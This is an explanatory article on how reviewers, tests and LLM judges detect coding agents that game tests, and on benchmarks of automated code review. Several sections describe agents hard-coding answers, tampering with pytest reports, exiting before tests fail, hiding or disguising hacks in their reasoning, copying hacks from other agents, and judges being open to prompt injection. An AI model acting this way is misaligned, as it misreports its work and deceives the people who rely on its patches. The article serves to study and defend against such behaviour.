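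*EvilGenie* includes a real case of this kind. One contest problem required a particular number of decimal places for each answer, following no rule that the agent could have worked out. Claude Code's program calculated the answer correctly, then compared it with values from the tests to decide how to print it. For example, if the result was almost exactly 33.4, the program printed "33.4". Gabor and colleagues consider this legitimate because the constants affected only the formatting. Comparing the program's constants with those in the tests would flag it, and GPT-5 did flag it when used as a judge.

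### Held-out tests

Held-out tests provide stronger evidence because an agent can't copy answers it has never seen. The check runs the hidden tests on each finished patch and flags any patch that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. *EvilGenie* held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristic solutions, which use a shortcut that works for many inputs but doesn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one held-out test. A patch that fails many held-out tests is therefore more suspicious.

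Held-out tests missed three heuristic solutions by Claude Code, which passed every test because the tests covered too few kinds of input. They also missed some failed attempts at hacking. On the problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers three times, but two of those submissions failed the visible tests. Missing failed attempts doesn't matter much to a project deciding what to merge, because it would reject those submissions anyway, but it matters more to a researcher measuring how often an agent tries to cheat.

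A reviewer of an ordinary project can write a few hidden tests based on the issue after the agent has finished. GitHub also recommends asking the agent for a new test that fails on the old code. Yao and colleagues check existing benchmark tests the same way, by running them on the unpatched project. A test that already passes there can't show that the patch fixed anything. This check would expose the scikit-learn assertion that accepts every possible number.

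### Changing the inputs

If a patch seems to contain a special case, a reviewer can change the input slightly and see whether the code still works. The reviewer needs some way of knowing the right answer for the new input. For `parse_duration`, changing "1h30m" to "2h5m" exposes patch C, while patch A still gives the right answer.

Sometimes the reviewer only needs to know how two outputs should relate. For instance, the output for "46s" should be one more than the output for "45s", whatever format the function uses for its results. This kind of check, called perturbation, can also clear a legitimate patch. If the constant comparison flagged A because of the number 60, changing the input from "1m" to "3m" would give 180, the correct result.

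Yao and colleagues used perturbation on the Open Library patch. The benchmark restored its official test file before grading, which made no difference because the agent hadn't edited any tests. The auditing agent wrote a test that could vary the number of conflicting notes, and the patch failed once there were two.

Changing an input slightly won't reveal a shortcut that covers a wide range of inputs. Gabor and colleagues describe heuristic solutions that solve small cases properly but return a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones. A reviewer who slightly changed a small input would keep getting correct answers. To find the fault, they would have to read the code and choose an input large enough to trigger the fixed answer.

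### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well the tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the code, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on every copy. These altered copies are called mutants, and the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. The usual score is:

```text
mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)
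```

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original code, so no test could kill it. Deciding which mutants are equivalent can take human judgement.

Suppose an agent submits patch A but also weakens the test for "1h30m", so that it accepts any positive number. Four mutants of patch A show the effect:

| Change to patch A | Original tests | Weakened tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3600 becomes 3601 | Killed | Survives |
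| 60 becomes 61 | Killed | Killed |
| 1 becomes 2 | Killed | Killed |
| Multiplication becomes addition | Killed | Killed |
| Mutation score | 100% | 75% |

The lower score shows that the edited tests check less than before, even though patch A passes both versions. A reviewer can also see from the surviving mutant that the tests no longer check the number of seconds in an hour.

But a gamed patch can also get a high score. Patch C could score 100%, because if the tool changed any of its three answers, one of the original tests would fail. Mutation testing is more useful for finding places where a hack could go unnoticed. Yao and colleagues use it this way to help their auditing agent decide where to write new tests. Mutation testing is also slow. With 200 mutants and a five-minute test suite, the tests would run for almost 17 hours unless the tool ran them in parallel or selected only the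 relevant ones.

### A language model reading the code

An LLM judge can catch suspicious code without a rule for each trick. The judges in *EvilGenie* received the problem and the agent's final code, but not the tests. They classified each submission as a hack, a heuristic solution or an honest attempt, and explained why. Gabor and colleagues tried several models as judges on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which they counted as hacks.

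| Judge | False alarms | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 2 | 6 |

With so few hacks, the differences between the top three could easily be due to chance. Both of GPT-5's misses were on a coding problem that had an incorrect test case. The agents had written code to match the wrong answer, which looked like an ordinary mistake to a judge that couldn't see the tests. Giving the judge the tests might have helped.

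The true number of misses could be higher, because people reviewed the flagged submissions but only spot-checked the others. A hack that every detector missed would probably have counted as honest. Contest solutions are also short and self-contained, and Gabor and colleagues point out that judges in *ImpossibleBench* did substantially worse on changes to real repositories than on contest problems. Unlike held-out tests, judges are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the code contains instructions such as to approve the patch.

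### What the trajectory adds

Some hacks don't show up in the diff. An agent might download the fix that maintainers later merged, or edit a test to make it pass and then restore it before submitting. The trajectory contains the commands that would reveal either hack, and may also show whether the agent tried an honest solution first. But a trajectory is usually far longer than the diff, so reading it takes a judge more time and money.

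*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark of how well models detect hacks in trajectories. Its 517 trajectories average about 26 messages each, and 249 of them contain no hack. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, wrote the trajectories, including the user's messages. Three software engineers then checked them for realism and for hacks, and accepted about 81%. Deshpande and colleagues tested six models, either on one trajectory at a time or on groups of five or ten.

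GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did best, with a score of 45% on single trajectories and 63% in groups. Deshpande and colleagues call this score the "Detection Rate", but it isn't the share of hacks that the model found. It is a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for both kinds of trajectory:

```text
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro F1 = (F1 for hacked trajectories + F1 for honest ones) / 2
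```

On the full set of 517 trajectories, a detector that never flagged anything would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result. Claude Opus 4.5 had no false positives when it was given trajectories one at a time, but it missed so many hacks that it scored below GPT-5.2. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it was given trajectories in groups of ten.

Groups of trajectories probably help because the model can compare a suspect trajectory with normal behaviour. Models also identified the type of hack better when more of the trajectories in the group contained no hack. During training, an agent often attempts the same task several times, which provides a group to compare. An ordinary pull request comes from one attempt, so a team would have to pay for more attempts or compare it with trajectories from other tasks.

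The models were fairly good at naming the type of hack when it involved tests, scoring between 0.6 and 0.95. They scored only 0 to 0.4 on hacks that depended on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. Reviewers often need the trajectory to catch these hacks, because the final code may look fine.

Deshpande and colleagues also read a sample of the models' explanations to see why they missed hacks. Models tended to trust a trajectory if the user had accepted the result, even though the user may not have noticed the hack. They were also too trusting when the agent had admitted a flaw in its work, and they sometimes dismissed a hack as poor engineering. A judge might do better if it assessed the agent's commands and code before reading the conversation.

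### When the reasoning hides the hack

An agent's written reasoning can be useful evidence if the agent mentions the hack. Hu and colleagues tested how often this happens by training four small open models on hard contest problems, using a grader that the three known tricks could fool. In one version, the models first learned about the tricks from synthetic documents, and their instructions didn't mention hacking.

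Claude Opus 4.8 then read the reasoning that came with each confirmed hack and classified it by whether the model that produced the hack acknowledged the trick, disguised it as something legitimate such as a security measure, or hid it by writing as if it had made an honest attempt.

| Model | Acknowledged | Disguised | Hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 69.9% | 0.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.8% | 1.4% | 28.8% |
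| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

A judge that relied on Llama's and Gemma's reasoning would have missed almost all of their hacks, even though their training didn't reward hiding them. The hacks were often obvious in the code. Gemma's entire solution was usually one command that ended the program before any test could fail.

In another version of the experiment, the instructions described the tricks and either encouraged or discouraged their use. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B acknowledged the trick in 98% of its hacks when asked to hack, and hid it in 97% when told not to. The smaller Qwen model often disguised the trick instead, especially when told that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack. It could still recognise the tricks as hacks when asked about them in general, so it hadn't simply forgotten what they were.

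These labels seem fairly reliable. A person who classified 150 of the larger Qwen model's hacks agreed with Claude Opus 4.8 on 93.3% of them, though the person found slightly less hiding and disguise. The percentages may not apply to the large models behind commercial agents, because the models in this experiment were small and were instructed to keep their reasoning brief, which makes it easier to leave something out. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat innocent-looking reasoning as evidence of an honest patch.

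### How much a flag is worth

If gamed patches are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 patches pass their tests and 20 of them (2%) are gamed, close to the 2.3% that METR found in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, according to Gabor and colleagues. METR's judge missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs. At those rates, a judge would flag about 17 of the 20 gamed patches and about 45 of the 980 honest ones, so only 27% of its flags would be right.

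The general formula is:

```text
share of flags that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

p = share of patches that are gamed
r = share of gamed patches that the detector flags
f = share of honest patches that the detector flags
```

GPT-5 as a judge in *EvilGenie* missed the same share of hacks but had a false-alarm rate of only 1%. That difference matters a great deal, and so does the number of hacks:

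| Share of patches that are gamed | Flags that are right, with 1% false alarms | Flags that are right, with 4.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 8% |
| 2% | 63% | 27% |
| 10% | 90% | 67% |

Kim and colleagues saw this effect in practice, when language models confirmed only about 6% of the runs that their simple rules had flagged.

A team that rejected every flagged patch would therefore throw away a lot of good work. It could instead run a second check on the flagged patches. Suppose this check catches 80% of the gamed patches that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. In the example with 62 flags, about 13 gamed patches and 2 honest ones would remain flagged, so roughly 86% of the remaining flags would be right. However, the two checks together would miss seven of the original 20 gamed patches, while the first check alone would miss three.

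This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two language models might both misread the same harmless constants. Running the code on changed inputs is a better second check because it doesn't depend on how suspicious the code looks.

### Audits that write new tests

Yao and colleagues combine several of these methods in TESTJACK, which looks for a test that proves a passing patch wrong. An auditing agent based on GPT-5.5 works in five steps:

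1. It sets up three copies of the project, one with the agent's patch, one with the benchmark's reference solution and one with neither.
2. It divides the request into separate requirements and notes which of them the existing tests cover.
3. It looks for untested code, signs of gaming and ordinary faults.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the agent's patch and pass on the reference solution.
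5. It writes a report that explains the fault and why the original tests missed it.

Another agent then rejects any test that requires something the request didn't specify, because a reference solution always includes some arbitrary choices. In one task, the program had to report when a monitored website had recovered after two successful checks. The request didn't specify whether to reset the counter before or after making the report. The reference solution reported a count of 0, while all seven passing patches that Yao and colleagues audited reported 2. A test based on the reference solution alone would have wrongly failed all seven. If the request doesn't state a requirement and most models skip it, Yao and colleagues blame the request.

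The overall rejection rate of 34.4%, which includes honest omissions, hides wide differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Share rejected by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |

Counting these patches as failures lowers the agents' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The patches for the two SWE-bench benchmarks are among the most recent evidence, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them for benchmark versions the researchers downloaded in August 2026.

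The researchers estimate that the full audit cost about $9 per patch on the first three benchmarks. They also tried a cheaper version, which audits up to three randomly chosen patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the patches the full audit rejected, at 15.4% of the cost. But only about half of its rejections matched the full audit's, largely because a test based on an unclear request could fail many patches at once. SWE-ABS, a tool that writes extra tests without seeing any agent's patch, found only 9.9% of the patches the full audit rejected, so reading the patches first evidently helps an auditor decide what to test.

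An ordinary project can't copy this procedure exactly, because it has no reference solution. Its maintainers can still ask an automated reviewer to support a flag with a failing test, but someone has to check that the test follows from the request.

### Hacks that spread between agents

A gamed patch that goes undetected can become an example for later agents, because agents look for existing code to imitate. Hu and colleagues tested this by showing agents three, five or ten solutions to other problems, written by a small model that had learned to cheat. All of these solutions had passed the vulnerable grader. The agents then had to solve a new problem, without being told to cheat.

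Given ten examples from a Qwen model that tampered with pytest's reports, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a confirmed hack in 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. The rate was 17.4% for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5 could see its test failures and try again, it hacked 24.9% of the problems it had failed at first. Testing an agent on a single attempt can therefore miss hacking that appears when it retries after a failure.

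Hu and colleagues also worked out when a hack would spread along a chain of agents, each learning from the previous agent's passing solutions. If hacks are still rare, their share in the next agent's passing solutions is roughly the current share multiplied by R:

```text
R = k × a / u

k = number of example solutions each agent sees
a = chance that an agent hacks after seeing one hacked example
u = chance that it passes when none of the examples is hacked
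```

Suppose each agent sees five examples and has a 10% chance of copying a single hack. If it can solve 80% of the problems without help, R is 5 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.6, and the hack dies out. If it can solve only 40%, R is 1.25 and the hack spreads. Hacks spread more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to crowd them out.

In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, the hacks became harder to recognise. Later agents placed a command that ended the program inside otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it, which became more common and more persuasive along the chain. A reviewer should therefore check what such a command does before reading the comment justifying it.

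Hu and colleagues then added a separate model to accept or reject each solution. It blocked most hacks, but most of the models they tried in this role accepted more hacks when they could see that the solution had passed its tests. The strictest models rejected some genuine solutions. A team could reduce the influence of test results by having the reviewer judge the code before seeing them.

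## How many wrong patches reviewers catch

Researchers need a record of what was wrong with the code before they can score an automated reviewer. They build that record in different ways, which is one reason the published shares of known problems that reviewers find range from 8% to 80%.

### How researchers score a reviewer

Suppose an agent's pull request for `parse_duration` duplicates `split_units` and also has the single-digit bug, so it fails on "12h". A human reviewer comments on the duplication but misses the bug, which a user reports a month later. An automated reviewer then checks the same pull request and returns two findings, first a suggestion for a clearer variable name and second a warning about "12h".

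The review gets no credit if researchers score it against the human comment, because the person wrote only about duplication. If they check whether it found the known bug, it passes when they count two findings and fails when they count one. If they check only whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the patch, rejecting it over the variable name scores the same as rejecting it over "12h".

Older benchmarks compared the wording of automated and human comments, which can miss when both make the same point. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a pull request to python-telegram-bot. A person and Codex both warned that a function would crash when given `[1]`, but their comments scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU-4, a common measure of shared phrases.

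An LLM judge can match comments that are worded differently, but it may overlook differences that matter. In a change to PostHog, a person asked for a text field without a length limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it, and an LLM judge treated the two comments as equivalent.

Zhang and colleagues built c-CRAB, a benchmark that uses tests to score automated reviewers. They turned each human review comment into a test that fails on the original change and passes once someone has addressed the comment. A coding agent revises the code using only the automated reviewer's comments, and the reviewer gets credit if the test then passes. The reviewer doesn't have to match the human's wording, but it gets no credit for a correct warning about a problem the human reviewers missed.

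Benchmarks based on known bugs usually report recall within a limited number of findings:

```text
recall@k = tasks where one of the top k findings describes the known bug
           / all tasks
```

The limit, k, represents how many comments a developer is willing to read. This measure doesn't penalize false alarms. A reviewer that lists the real bug fifth succeeds at k = 5, even if the first four findings are wrong.

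Scoring a reviewer's decisions to accept or reject patches gives two error rates. False success is the share of wrong patches that the reviewer accepts, and false alarm is the share of correct patches that it rejects. These rates are the most useful for a merge gate, but they don't measure whether the reviewer's reasons were good.

### Tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, which tests whether reviewers find bugs that people later confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 public repositories in five languages, and 800 more from two large private repositories at one company.

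Half of the public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before the merge. The researchers found these by searching review threads, then used a language model to filter out comments about style, naming and other matters. The other half contain bugs that people found after the merge. Yang and colleagues traced these back in four steps:

1. They found pull requests that fixed a reported bug.
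2. They took the lines that each fix changed or deleted and used `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed a line.
3. They chose the earlier pull request responsible for the largest share of those lines.
4. They had a language model check whether those lines had really introduced the bug.

The last step matters because a commit that only reformatted a line also looks like the line's source. This step cut the pairs from 1,168 to 736. Removing badly described bugs left 689, from which the researchers sampled 500. Of the 40 finished tasks they checked by hand, 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have found with the information available.

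Each reviewing agent receives the repository, the diff, and the pull request's title and description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings ranked by severity, and three LLM judges vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. The judges agreed closely with people on a sample of 40 reviews.

### What CRBugBench found

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the public bugs within its top five findings, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the newest Opus model five months earlier. The table averages the two halves of the public tasks:

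| Model | Bug in top finding | Bug in top five | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 56% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 33% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

Opus 5 leads Opus 4.6 by 24 percentage points when all five findings count, but by only 6 points when just the top one does. Much of the improvement therefore comes from longer lists, as Opus 4.6 averaged only about two findings out of a possible five. CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms, so these figures don't show how many of Opus 5's extra findings were wrong.

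The bugs that people had caught before the merge were easier for every model. Opus 5 found 79.6% of those, compared with 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

Yang and colleagues tested the four strongest models on the private repositories, where performance dropped by as much as 25.5%. About a fifth of the drop occurred because a reviewer could see only 22.8% of the private bugs in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. The rest may have occurred because the models lacked knowledge about the company's products. The models may also have seen the public projects, including later fixes, during training, whereas the private code was new to them.

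### Which changes and bugs are hard

Yang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of several features of a change. It gives an odds ratio for each feature. If an agent has an even chance of finding a bug, the odds are 1, and an odds ratio of 2 would raise them to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. The right-hand column applies each ratio to a bug that the agent would otherwise have a 50% chance of finding:

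| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
| The diff is much larger than average (one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.59 | 37% |
| The pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| The bug affects usability instead of function | 0.45 | 31% |

Diffs that mixed source code, tests and settings were also harder to review. Neither the programming language nor the size of the repository made a significant difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents do worse on bug fixes because they focus on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it might break. These are associations in existing data, so splitting a large pull request in two wouldn't necessarily raise the reviewer's chances by the amounts shown.

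### How the agents looked for bugs

Agents spent 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code (9.7% for Opus 5 and 6.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol). Running code helped Opus 5 find a few bugs that the other models missed. In a review of GitExtensions, for example, the model installed the development tools and built a small test to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program.

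In another review, of the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages to try the new code on. Yang and colleagues say they restricted internet access, but evidently didn't block it completely. Their AI-assisted audit of the trajectories found no cheating.

When agents missed a bug, they had usually still opened the file that contained it. The six largest models opened that file in 95.6% of runs and reported a problem in it in 80.2%, but described the actual bug in only 56.2%.

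Some of these failures came from misplaced trust. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the pull request description and a code comment both described what a condition was meant to do, but the code did something else. Every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and checked other parts of the file against it.

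This is a particular concern with agent-written code, because an agent that misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in its description and comments.

### What extra spending buys

The cheapest improvement was a prompt that asked for a comprehensive list of findings. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 5.8 percentage points for about 10% more money, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 5.3 points at about the same cost as before. The prompt didn't help Opus 5, which already wrote long lists. Opus 5's score rose 0.3 points on bugs caught before the merge and fell 1.8 points on the others.

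Most recent models have an effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers, and raising it also helped. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from about 36% at low effort to 57% at the maximum, but the cost rose more than 23-fold.

Using several agents was less cost-effective. When an agent combined five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose by 4.7 points at about 5.5 times the cost. On average, the multi-agent arrangements that Yang and colleagues tried raised the score by 2.8 points at 3.7 times the cost. An arrangement in which one agent assigned tasks to others found more of the bugs that people had missed, but fewer of those they had caught.

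Changing the tool that runs a model can also change the cost of a review, even if nobody chooses a new arrangement of agents. When Yang and colleagues ran Opus 5 in Claude Code instead of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, the model started about nine extra agents per review, and the cost rose sharply.

### Comparing people with agents

Yang and colleagues report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and both together 82.1%. People score exactly 50% because half of the bugs chosen for the benchmark were ones that human reviewers had caught, and the other half were ones they had missed. If three quarters had been bugs that reviewers had caught, people would have scored 75%.

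The combined figure follows in the same way. People catch the whole of one half by definition, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half:

```text
0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%
```

The 64.2% is the useful result because these are real bugs that human reviewers missed and an agent could have reported in time. The figure leaves out bugs nobody has found yet.

Yang and colleagues also found that people were better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. How the bugs were selected could partly explain this too. Users rarely file bug reports about hard-to-maintain code, so such problems would mostly enter the benchmark through review comments, which count as human catches.

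### Why other benchmarks give lower figures

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench-v2* that the best systems detected only about a third of known defects. Zhang and colleagues put the figure on c-CRAB at 41.5% (97 of 234 tests passed) for four tools combined, and at 32.1% for the best single tool, Claude Code.

| Benchmark | What the reviewer has to find | Reviewers tested | Best single reviewer |
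|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | Confirmed bugs, half caught before the merge and half after | Ten models with access to the repository | 72% |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Bugs fixed after the merge | Four models with only the diff and description, and Gemini Code Assist | 34% |
| c-CRAB | Points that human reviewers raised | Claude Code, Codex, Devin and PR-Agent | 32% |

Pereira and colleagues traced the bugs behind the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that introduced them, which left 174 usable cases. Their strongest models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, which are older than most of the models in CRBugBench. Neither could open other files or run code. Both did better when they could reread and revise their reviews.

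Both studies tested GPT-5 mini. It found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 after revising its reviews. In CRBugBench, it found 33.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and 54.7% of those they had caught. So the two benchmarks may be about equally hard where they cover similar bugs. CRBugBench's higher figures seem to come mainly from newer models and from including bugs that human reviewers had caught. The two sets contain different bugs, so the similar scores don't show that access to the repository is useless.

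Counts of the bugs reviewers find are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the judge. Pereira and colleagues scored the same reviews with three language models, which agreed on which reviewers were better but not on how many bugs each had found. Human experts also disagreed when three of them classified 60 comments, with agreement between pairs ranging from 48% to 75%.

CR-Bench-v2 also shows that useful comments are a poor sign of how many bugs a reviewer finds. The judges considered 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

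Scores on c-CRAB are low for a different reason, which is that its tests check for whatever human reviewers asked for, including changes to design and documentation. About 82% of the tests inspect the text or structure of the code without running it. In the PostHog example, the test looks for the word `TextField`, so a different solution to the same problem would fail. A reviewer's score also depends on a second agent carrying out its advice.

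Human reviewers score 100% on c-CRAB because the tests come from their comments. Zhang and colleagues inspected 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful, so the tools often raised valid points that the human reviewers hadn't. c-CRAB is a good measure of whether a tool can replace a particular person's comments, but not of how many bugs it finds.

### How many passing patches are wrong

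Every task in CRBugBench contains a known bug, but a team that receives a stream of patches also needs to know how many are wrong to begin with. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch counts as a success if it passes tests taken from the original project. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had already passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and the leading agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

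Yu and colleagues added tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests from the issue and the official fix, loosened any that depended on the details of that fix, and added tests for related lines that no test had run. Then a model wrote altered versions of the official fix. It added a new test to catch any faulty version that passed all the tests, and relaxed any test that a correct version failed.

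One task involved how Django, a Python web framework, passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text, but 25 agent patches did not:

```python
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)   # official fix
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd        # rejected patches
```

The original test used a text password, so both versions passed. The rejected patches fail if someone enters the password as a number. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong, but as they summarise it, the issue is only a request for a different way of starting the program. A maintainer could reasonably say that a password should be text.

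Stronger tests can therefore reject valid patches as well as faulty ones. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies and concluded that when a patch differs from the official fix, researchers should investigate the difference before judging the patch. They cite one study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' own code, and some of those changed a different part of the program. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and repaired overly specific tests in 53.

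The TESTJACK audit's figure for the same benchmark, 7.6%, may be lower because the audit did not allow tests of unstated requirements and because a newer model wrote its patches.

Maintainers apply a broader standard than any of these tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

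METR adjusted its estimate for inconsistency among the reviewers. The maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the benchmark's tests.

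The "roughly half" includes patches that maintainers rejected only for poor code quality, as well as patches that failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so it isn't a rate of wrong patches. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, and the maintainers had no CI results. METR doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept.

### Accepting and rejecting whole patches

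Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested whether a reviewer can stop wrong patches that pass weak tests. They took 90 agent-written Django patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct, according to the stronger SWE-ABS tests and a later check of the labels.

Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed all 90 patches at low, medium and high effort. Each model could read the issue and the whole repository, run code and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the tests used to label the patches. It was prompted to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

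| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
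| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

The reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. Higher effort helped all three models, but Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. Haiku at high effort accepted only slightly more wrong patches than Opus at medium, for about 8% of the cost, though the sample is too small to show that they are equally good.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the fault that made it wrong. A team could therefore catch more wrong patches by reading the reviewer's comments as well as its verdict. In 18 of its 70 acceptances at low effort, Opus did no reasoning before answering.

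Remembering the official fix didn't seem to help Opus catch wrong patches. Given only the text of the issues, Opus could reproduce about two thirds of the changed lines in the official fixes that didn't appear in that text. When it drew on this memory in a review, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the patches in those reviews may also have been harder to judge.

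The biggest doubt is whether the patches labelled wrong are actually wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 checked all 55 and judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. The rest were unclear or had no failing test. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23 patches (35%), and the benefit of higher effort was no longer statistically reliable for any model.

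If all 32 patches were in fact correct, Opus at high effort would have wrongly rejected 15 of them, and its false alarm rate would rise from 6% to 25%.

Shen and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance only for Opus, so the results for Sonnet and Haiku are exploratory. They also corrected 11 of the 90 labels after seeing the reviews, though they checked all 90 using written rules. The original labels lead to the same conclusions about the hypotheses. All the patches are for one public Python project.

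Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI reviewer check each patch, and Zhang is a member of the project. An AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. The authors say they reviewed the work. They have published most of the data and code, so others can check the main figures, but no person checked the judgement that 32 of the tests may go beyond the issue.

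### Wrong patches left after review

A reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong patches can still improve what a project merges, because it accepts nearly all the correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are still wrong is:

```text
share still wrong = w × s / (w × s + (1 − w) × (1 − a))

w = share of incoming patches that are wrong
s = false success (share of wrong patches accepted)
a = false alarm (share of correct patches rejected)
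```

Shen and colleagues set w at 16.7%, the share of passing Django patches that the SWE-ABS tests reject. At that rate, 167 of every 1,000 passing patches would be wrong and 833 would be correct. Opus at high effort would accept about 76 of the wrong patches and 785 of the correct ones, so 8.8% of the patches it accepted (76 of 861) would be wrong. It would reject about 91 wrong patches and 48 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be mistakes.

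The same calculation for all nine settings gives:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 12.2% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 14.3% | 13.8% | 10.3% |

At best, review roughly halves the share of wrong patches, from 16.7% to 8.8%. The share that remains depends heavily on how many incoming patches are wrong. Assuming the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, if half of the incoming patches were wrong, 32.5% of those that Opus accepted at high effort would be wrong. If 7.6% were wrong, as in the TESTJACK audit, about 3.8% of the accepted patches would be.

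## When the same model writes and reviews, and when reviewers become training rewards

A coding agent often checks its work before submitting it, so many of the faults that reach a reviewer are ones the agent already missed. If the same model reviews the change, it may miss them again.

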